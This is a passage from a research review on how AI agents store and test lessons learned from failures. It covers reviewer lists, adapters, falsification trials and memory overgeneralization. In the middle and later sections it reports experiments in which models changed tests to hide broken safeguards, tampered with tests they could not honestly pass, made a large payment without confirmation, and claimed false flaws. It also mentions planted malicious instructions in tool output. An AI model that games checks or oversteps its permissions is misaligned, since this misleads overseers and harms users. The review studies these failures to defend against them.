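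The 68 descriptions fell into four types. The researchers removed "ineffective search query" by hand because it concerned single actions more than plans. The other three were failing to check an answer against every condition in the question, persisting with a tool that doesn't work, and relying on search summaries without reading the pages. Before the agent acts on a new plan, a separate reviewer checks it against this list and revises the plan if necessary. This should also reduce the risk that a lesson goes unused, since the agent doesn't have to remember the list while it works.

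On GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks, the original agent solved 46.1%. Adding the reviewer and the ability to change plans partway through raised this to 50.3%, and adding the list of errors raised it to 58.2%, a further 13 tasks. The list came entirely from other question sets, so its benefit did transfer to new tasks. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 59.4% with the full system, even though the list described GPT-4.1's mistakes.

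These results don't show how much the sorting contributed, because Wang and colleagues didn't test a list that included execution errors. The successful runs used for comparison, the stronger model that wrote the diagnoses and the editing by hand could all have helped. Planning errors also correspond only roughly to method errors. Each of the 32 questions had at least one success, so the agent sometimes checked every condition. It may have known the right procedure but often skipped a step, in which case the list reminds it of that procedure rather than teaching it a new one.

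A system can label the cause of each mistake and still mix slips with wrong methods in the advice it writes. In *Learn Like Humans* (Hou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a model assigns each wrong answer to one of six causes, including conceptual misunderstanding, misreading and calculation error. If a misunderstanding leads to a calculation error, the misunderstanding takes priority. But the system then groups failures by the type and topic of the question, rather than by cause, and writes advice for each group. A misunderstood law and a slip in multiplication can therefore contribute to the same advice on thermodynamics calculations, and no step removes the slips.

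The advice still helped in most tests. When the system chose the best style of advice for each category, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores with step-by-step prompting rose from 65.8% to 70.5% on general knowledge and from 16.4% to 22.2% on hard science questions. Without step-by-step prompting, short warnings lowered the general knowledge score from 64.0% to 60.7%. These are old models, and no test compared the advice with a version written without the labels.

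### The strongest case for learning from failure

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that an agent can learn lasting lessons from its own failures. Its method, Self-Direction, stores each lesson in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a program can load or remove without changing the original weights. After a failure, the agent reflects on its run and writes up to 24 short examples of what to do instead. Training an adapter on these takes about a minute and a half. The agent then tries again with the adapter, and if that fails, it removes the adapter and makes one last attempt.

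Qwen3.6-27B's score on GAIA rose from 38.8% to 55.8% with a method that uses adapters. Allowing up to three plain attempts raised it to 49.7%, so much of the gain came from trying again. Seven of the 28 recovered tasks came from the last attempt without an adapter. Putting reflections in the context instead of an adapter lowered the score by 10.3 points. That fits the idea that agents don't always use what they read, though the adapters also benefited from the practice examples.

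A stronger result is that fixes from stored adapters were much more likely to last than fixes from lucky retries, though the adapters fixed only a few more tasks. The researchers returned three times to each of 185 failures from three sets of tasks, allowing up to two attempts each time. Plain retries solved 42 the first time, but only 18 on all three occasions. With stored adapters, the agent solved 52 the first time and 35 on all three. Most of the failures remained unsolved either way.

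The lessons also transferred to some extent. Kansal and colleagues trained 28 adapters on GAIA's easiest tasks, then tried them on 86 harder ones. The score rose from 40.7% to 51.2%, about seven tasks more than the 43% achieved with two plain attempts. The base model's results vary (it solved 35 of these tasks in this test and 31 in another), so the true benefit could be smaller. In a second test, three adapters from one category of office work solved three of the six tasks that the agent had failed in another category.

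These results are consistent with those of Zhao and colleagues because the two methods expose the agent to different risks. The agents that learned from failures alone had their lessons available on every held-out task, including tasks they would have solved without help, so a bad lesson could lower their scores. Self-Direction always runs the unchanged model first and loads an adapter only after a known failure, so a bad lesson can waste an attempt but can't turn a success into a failure. This order matters because the model performs worse with the wrong adapter than with none. The protection depends on a person or system reporting the failure, and the agents in the other experiment never received such reports.

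## Testing how far a fix should apply

If an agent will read a lesson before every task, someone first has to find out which tasks the lesson helps with and which ones it makes the agent do worse on.

### How a sound lesson spreads too far

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, define overgeneralization by comparing three sets of situations:

- S, the situations in which the original experience supports the lesson
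- C, the situations that the written note claims to cover
- A, the situations in which the agent acts on the note

Suppose a solver learns from 52 − 27 that it must reduce the tens digit after a borrow. If its note is "always reduce the tens digit", C is larger than S, and a solver that follows the note will answer 21 instead of 31 to 58 − 27. Liang and colleagues call this write-time overgeneralization. If the note is correctly written as "after borrowing, reduce the digit you borrowed from" and the solver still answers 21, A is larger than both C and S. This is read-time overgeneralization, and a more careful note may not prevent it.

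Zhang and colleagues, who studied how notes get worse with rewriting, give an example of the first kind. In a simulated science laboratory, a model stored the advice that changing a substance's state may require a lighter, a fire source or an oven. The advice covers every change of state, including freezing.

Liang and colleagues measured the effect of such notes by having models write them after ordinary sessions, then loading them into new sessions where they did not apply. In one experiment, the models did minor chores such as deleting an old to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". With that note loaded, the model sent a simulated $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account in all ten attempts, whereas it raised the problem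 every time without the note.

Across 200 high-stakes tasks, Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without asking in about 80% of runs when it had its own notes, 33% when it had a transcript of the original session, and under 1% when it had no memory. A transcript records only what happened, so the 33% comes entirely from how the model read it. Claude Fable 5 was much less affected, going ahead without asking in about 5% of runs with notes.

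A judging model rated 93% of the notes as broader than the user's instruction. Notes with the broadest wording led to unsafe actions 86% of the time, but those with fairly narrow wording still did so 79% of the time. The wording of a lesson is therefore a poor guide to its effect, and testing its scope requires watching what an agent does with it.

A second experiment is closer to learning a method. Each model repaired ten small programs whose code was correct and locked, but whose tests still expected an older behaviour. Updating the test was the right repair, and the models often recorded it as a procedure. The researchers then reversed the situation in 50 new cases. Now the test was right and the locked code contained a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave an unknown role an administrator's rights. The model should have left the test failing and reported the defect. The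 table shows how often it instead changed the test so that the defect no longer showed:

| Model | No memory | Transcript of the repairs | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

In 79% of the altered tests, the model kept the input and changed the expected answer to the faulty one, the same edit that had been right during the original repairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 hid the defect in 36% of runs without memory and in 96% of runs with notes.

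Models also apply lessons about tone too broadly. After users asked for strict criticism of their work, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

These rates don't measure how often the problem occurs in normal use, because the researchers chose every test task to lie outside the note's proper scope. The figures for broken safeguards also come from only six notes per model. Opus 4.8's rate was 8% after five repairs, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen, so individual notes probably affect the rate a lot. And since the notes came from instructions and successful repairs, the experiments test how models use a stored lesson, not how well they diagnose a failure. They do establish that a lesson can be correct where it was learned and harmful elsewhere. Testing the note on a few broken safeguards before keeping it would have revealed the harm.

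### Trying a lesson before keeping it

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, build that kind of trial into the agent's memory. Their method, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), treats each lesson as a hypothesis and tries to refute it. It works as follows:

1. After a task, a language model writes a lesson in four parts: when it applies, what to change, what should follow and how to check it. For example, when a user asks for a round-trip flight and gives both dates, the agent should select "round trip" and fill in both dates before searching. The search should then contain both dates, and a program can check the result in the booking database.
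2. The system gathers test cases, called probes. By default there are eight tasks the lesson should help, 16 look-alike cases meant to expose a lesson that is too broad, and 16 tasks the agent already solves. The look-alikes include cases close to the edge of the lesson's stated scope and cases that resemble the original task but need different behaviour.
3. The agent attempts every probe with and without the lesson, which it has only temporarily.
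4. The system keeps the lesson, narrows it and tests it again, or rejects it.

Let Δ(x) be the score on probe x with the lesson minus the score without it. Scores run from 0 to 1. The three measures are:

target gain = average of Δ(x) over the tasks the lesson should help

falsification failure rate = share of look-alikes where Δ(x) < 0 or the expected result does not appear

regression damage = average drop in score over the solved tasks, counting any improvement as 0

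If a test case only looks like one the lesson covers, the "expected result" must be that the lesson changes nothing. Otherwise, a correct one-way booking would count against the round-trip rule.

The system keeps a lesson if its target gain is at least 0.03, its falsification failure rate is at most 0.05 and its regression damage is at most 0.01. If the gain is large enough but the lesson fails elsewhere, the system tries once to find a narrower condition that excludes the failures and keeps most of the successes.

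One lesson was to edit the existing calendar event whenever a user mentioned rescheduling. It raised the score on target tasks by 10.4 points but failed on three of 16 look-alikes, for instance when the user wanted a second event. The system narrowed the lesson to cases with exactly one matching event and an explicit request to change its time. The gain fell to 7.6 points, but the failures disappeared and the regression damage dropped from 2.7% to 0.8%. Another lesson was to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output. It also helped on some target tasks but failed on five of 16 look-alikes, some of which contained planted malicious instructions. No simple condition separated the cases where this lesson helped from those where it failed, so the system rejected it.

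### What the trial achieves

All the results below use the model DeepSeek-V3.1. ACE is an earlier method that keeps revising a stored set of advice without such a trial. A "harmful update" is a stored lesson that lowers performance on held-out tasks.

| Method | Target gain | Falsification failures | Regression damage | Harmful updates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 10.8% | 11.6% | 3.3% | 7.9% |
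| FGSE | 12.9% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| FGSE without look-alikes | 11.7% | 18.6% | 4.1% | 10.6% |
| FGSE without solved tasks | 12.2% | 8.9% | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| FGSE without narrowing | 10.6% | 6.4% | 1.8% | 4.4% |
| FGSE with a language model as judge | 10.1% | 13.8% | 3.9% | 9.4% |

FGSE agents also solved more tasks than ACE agents. They solved 39.8% of tasks on realistic websites, compared with 26.4% for ACE, and an average of 78.8% on simulated apps, compared with 68.2%. The strongest competing method on the websites, which used GPT-4o, solved 36.7%.

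The last column is more convincing than the falsification failures, because FGSE selects lessons by those failures and should score well on them. Removing the look-alikes nearly tripled the share of harmful lessons, and removing the verifier raised it almost as much. When a language model judged the probes, FGSE kept a larger share of harmful lessons than ACE, which has no trial. Most of FGSE's safety advantage therefore seems to depend on a reliable verifier.

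The overall rate of harmful updates, 3.6%, is hard to reconcile with the rates for each type of task. The rate is above 3.6% in ten of the 14 sets of tasks, including a test of memory over long conversations, where it is 13.1%. The rates are lowest for mathematics (1.9% for school mathematics) and short programming exercises, where answers are easiest to check.

The trial is also stricter, and less certain, than its thresholds suggest. With 16 look-alikes, one failure puts the failure rate at 6.25%, over the limit, so a lesson has to pass all of them. Tang and colleagues report an average failure rate of 1.28% for the lessons kept in one run, but it should have been zero unless that run used more look-alikes. Even a perfect score is fairly weak evidence that a lesson's true failure rate is low. A lesson that fails on 10% of all look-alikes would pass 16 in a row about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶).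 A lesson would have to pass 59 in a row for us to be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 5%.

Ordinary slips can make a harmless lesson look harmful. Suppose an agent slips on one task in ten, with or without the lesson, and attempts each probe once each way. A harmless lesson will appear to turn a success into a failure on 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of probes. The chance that this never happens on 32 look-alikes and solved tasks is 0.91³², or about 5%, so the trial would reject nearly every good lesson. Tang and colleagues reduce this noise with matching random seeds and repeated runs where they can. *Cortex* (2026), which tests rules for coding agents, reruns the tasks where results seem to have got worse and discards the rule only if a result is worse again.

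FGSE doesn't check whether the original failure was a method error or a slip, but results on the target tasks give some evidence. If the agent had only slipped, it should solve most of those tasks without the lesson, so the lesson could add little to its score. Eight tasks are too few to rely on, though, because one lucky success adds 12.5 points, four times the required gain.

### A faulty lesson or a sound one in the wrong place

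A harmful lesson may be wrong, or it may be right but applied where it doesn't belong. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Hao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tries to tell these apart in teams of agents. After a task, the system reruns the whole team with only one lesson available, then with none, and compares the scores. If the lesson did harm, a language model checks whether the situation fell within the lesson's stated scope. The model looks for a fault in the lesson only if the situation was within that scope.

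In one case, an agent moving balls between rooms had a rule to drop a ball only when it was carrying one and the target location was "reachable and valid". The agent could not tell from its observations whether the second condition was met, so it kept picking up and dropping the same ball. Its score fell from 0.75 without the rule to 0.50 with it. Deleting the condition restored the score. In the other case, an agent had a rule to keep only the credited director when a source listed several. The team then had to name a film's composer, and the agent rejected the correct answer because it was not the director's name. The score fell from 1 to 0. The system did not change this rule but marked it as out of place.

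Both lessons lowered the score, but swapping the remedies would have left one fault in place and damaged a useful rule.

The evidence that this sorting improves results is weak. On 60 planning problems, the full system scored 29.15, compared with 26.31 when it stored repairs without testing them and 27.40 when it did not use the stated scopes. Each figure comes from a single run. The main reported gain over having no memory is 12.76 points, but the 16.39 baseline comes from another paper. With Hao and colleagues' own software, the same agents scored 26.43 without lessons, so the gain is closer to 2.7 points.

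*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a simpler safeguard: applying a lesson only to the kind of task that produced it. This prevents the lesson from harming unrelated tasks but also from helping them.

### When a lesson is worth storing

Nobody can be certain that a failure was a method error, so storing a lesson is a bet. Let p be the probability of a method error. If it was one, the lesson will save G future tasks. If it was a slip, the lesson is needless and will spoil H tasks. Storing it has an expected value of

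pG − (1 − p)H

This is positive when

p > H / (G + H)

With G = 4 and H = 6, the probability of a method error must reach 6/10 = 0.6 to justify storing the lesson. In the earlier example of updating on one retry, a recurrence raised that probability to 0.885, well above the threshold. When slips recurred half the time, it reached only 0.44, too low to store the lesson.

Even certainty about the cause doesn't justify a lesson that is too broad. If four of ten future subtractions need a borrow, a solver that borrows without reducing the tens digit will get those four wrong. The lesson "always reduce the tens digit" would fix them but spoil the other six. G has to be the net gain, so here it is −2, and the lesson isn't worth storing at any p.

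Narrowing a lesson can change whether it is worth applying, even without new evidence about what caused the mistake. Suppose a narrower version saves three tasks after a method error and spoils only one after a slip. The probability of a method error, p, then has to exceed only 0.25 for the lesson to be worth applying, down from 0.6. At p = 0.3, which was too low to justify the broader lesson, the narrower one saves slightly more tasks than it spoils on average.

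The formula also shows when more testing is worthwhile. At p = 0.6, storing the lesson and discarding it both have an expected value of zero. Someone who knew the cause would store the lesson only after a method error and gain 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 tasks on average. At p = 0.885, knowing the cause would add only 0.115 × 6 = 0.69 tasks, because storing is already likely to be right. G and H are guesses until somebody tests the lesson on tasks like those where it will be used.

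### Testing the verdict itself

None of these trials tests a claim that a failure was a method error or a slip. The test proposed below combines their methods with repeated attempts and questions whose answers differ under rival rules. No study described here has run all of it.

Either diagnosis can be tested. If the failure was a method error, the model should repeat the error on new problems, giving the particular wrong answers that the faulty rule produces, and a general lesson should remove it. If it was a one-off slip, the model should mostly succeed on fresh attempts, and a new rule should help no more than an instruction to check the work.

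Suppose a solver writes 52 − 27 = 35, and the diagnosis is that it borrows without reducing the tens digit. The proposed lesson is "after borrowing, reduce the digit you borrowed from by one". The two verdicts predict:

| Test | Method error | One-off slip |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts at 52 − 27 | Mostly 35 | Mostly 25 |
| 53 − 27, no lesson | Mostly 36 | Mostly 26 |
| 81 − 38, no lesson | Mostly 53 | Mostly 43 |
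| 53 − 27 and 81 − 38, with the lesson | Mostly 26 and 43 | Mostly 26 and 43, as before |
| 58 − 27, with the lesson | 31 | 31 |

The last row is there only to catch a lesson that is too broad.

The lesson might help only by prompting the solver to take care. To test this, the experimenters should also give the solver the new problems with only an instruction to check each answer by adding. Suppose the solver gets 8 of 20 new problems right without help, 9 with the instruction to check and 18 with the lesson. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 9 and 18 less than 1% of the time, so the lesson evidently provided something that checking did not. If the scores were 8, 17 and 18, the solver probably knew how to borrow and only needed to check its answers.

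If the test gives a model a second try at a failed problem, it also needs a retry with no guidance for comparison. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) gave models an open-ended task and found that an unguided retry did about as well as two of the kinds of reflection it tested.

Real results will often be mixed, and the pattern can still point to what to do next:

| Result | Likely meaning | Next step |
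|---|---|---|
| 36 and 53 recur, the lesson removes them, and 58 − 27 stays at 31 | Method error with a lesson of the right scope | Store the lesson |
| The lesson removes them, but 58 − 27 becomes 21 | Right diagnosis, lesson too broad or applied too widely | Narrow it and test again |
| The answers to 53 − 27 and 81 − 38 are 34 and 57 | Method error, but the solver takes the smaller digit from the larger | Write a different lesson |
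| 36 appears on about half the attempts and 26 on the rest | Wrong method used part of the time, or a frequent slip | Compare the lesson with a check |
| 35 recurs on 52 − 27, but the new problems are right | Slip tied to that calculation | Check that calculation and store no general rule |
| 36 and 53 recur even with the lesson | Lesson ignored or unclear, or a recurring slip | Read the working to see whether the solver tried to follow it |
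| Few errors recur, but scores rise slightly with the lesson | Chance, or the effect of a reminder | Do not store it unless it beats a check |

The fourth row is the hardest because we can't distinguish its two causes from the answers alone, and a reminder of the rule might help with both. In that case, naming the fault matters less than whether the lesson works better than a simple check without changing the answer to 58 − 27.

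A lesson can also work for the wrong reason. "Be careful with the tens digit" might remove the error without addressing borrowing. The specific wrong answers are therefore better evidence for the diagnosis than the improvement is, though the improvement is better evidence that the lesson is worth storing.

The test takes 120 runs: 20 fresh attempts, 20 new problems under three conditions each, and 20 look-alikes under two. When that is too many to run for every failure, the formula for storing a lesson can help decide which failures to test. FGSE already needs at least 80 runs per lesson, since the agent attempts 40 probes both with and without the lesson.

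### Probes written by the same model

A model that misunderstands borrowing might write the probe 53 − 27 and give 36 as the right answer instead of 26. Its lesson would then pass a test that contains the same mistake. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes this problem in software, where an agent's tests can confirm its own misreading of what the user wanted. Assigning the tests to a second agent helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the same misreading, for example from the first agent's code.

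Experiments in *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) support part of this worry. Tests that models wrote after seeing faulty code caught significantly fewer faults than tests they wrote independently, so whoever writes the probes should not see the failed attempt.

The test writer may not have to be a different model from the one that wrote the repair. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studied repairs to programs after a change in the software they relied on. The test writer's ability seems to have mattered more than its independence. Tests by the small model Qwen3-8B let through 24% of wrong repairs, compared with 7% for a separate test writer. A blind spot for its own mistakes doesn't seem to explain this gap, because when the researchers applied each model's tests to every model's repairs, the tests let through 16.1% of wrong repairs by the same model and 18.7% of those by other models.

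Self-written tests can also be too strict. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write tests from a description of the required program. Depending on the model, only 30% to 56% of the test suites accepted a correct program written by a person, and the suites rejected 13% to 84% of wrong programs. Claude Fable 5's suites accepted correct programs most often but also rejected the smallest share of wrong ones, though its rejection rate comes from only seven projects. A system that used such tests to choose which lessons to keep could discard good ones and keep bad ones.

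Where possible, a program should calculate the right answers, as it easily can for subtraction. Where that is harder, it helps to follow *Cortex*, which confirms that a check fails on the broken program and passes on the repaired one before using it.

### Learning to pass the test

A model that is shown why its lesson failed on certain probes can rewrite the lesson to fit just those probes. Tang and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee for a version of their method, but it requires that the final decision use fresh probes that the model did not use to write or narrow the lesson. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of situation the probes represent, so the lesson could still fail on real tasks of a kind that nobody thought to include.

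Repeated tries at a fixed test make it more likely that a useless repair will pass by chance, even if the model isn't trying to game the test. Hao and colleagues' system can propose up to nine repairs for a lesson and tests them all on the same few tasks. If a useless repair had a 10% chance of passing, at least one of nine such repairs would pass about 61% of the time (1 − 0.9⁹). The design in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* includes four private tests that the model proposing changes never sees. Replacing such tests regularly would make them harder to learn.

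Agents may also tamper with the test. Liang and colleagues ran models on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an honest agent can't pass. Opus 4.8 edited the tests in 21% of runs without memory and in 68% when it had notes from its earlier, legitimate repairs. An agent that can edit its own probes could pass any trial, so the probes should be kept where it can't change them.

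### Tasks without a verifier

For many tasks, such as writing a legal memo or giving advice, no program can score the result with much confidence, and the results for FGSE suggest that a language model is a poor substitute as judge. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their replays are similarly limited to tasks that the system can rerun and score automatically.

Part of the proposed test still works, because one can check a predicted error without knowing the right answer. If the prediction is that a solver will answer 36 to 53 − 27, one only has to compare its answer with 36. If a research agent is diagnosed as relying on search summaries without opening the pages, one can check its record on new questions to see whether it does so again. This can confirm that the habit recurs, but finding out whether changing it improves the answers still takes someone able to judge them.

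*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends handling tasks without executable checks separately, because weak substitute checks make a gate look more complete than it is. If a lesson has no executable check, a person could compare results with and without it, and the lesson would stay provisional until then. Liang and colleagues also suggest that agents with stored preferences ask the user before treating one as permission for an irreversible action.
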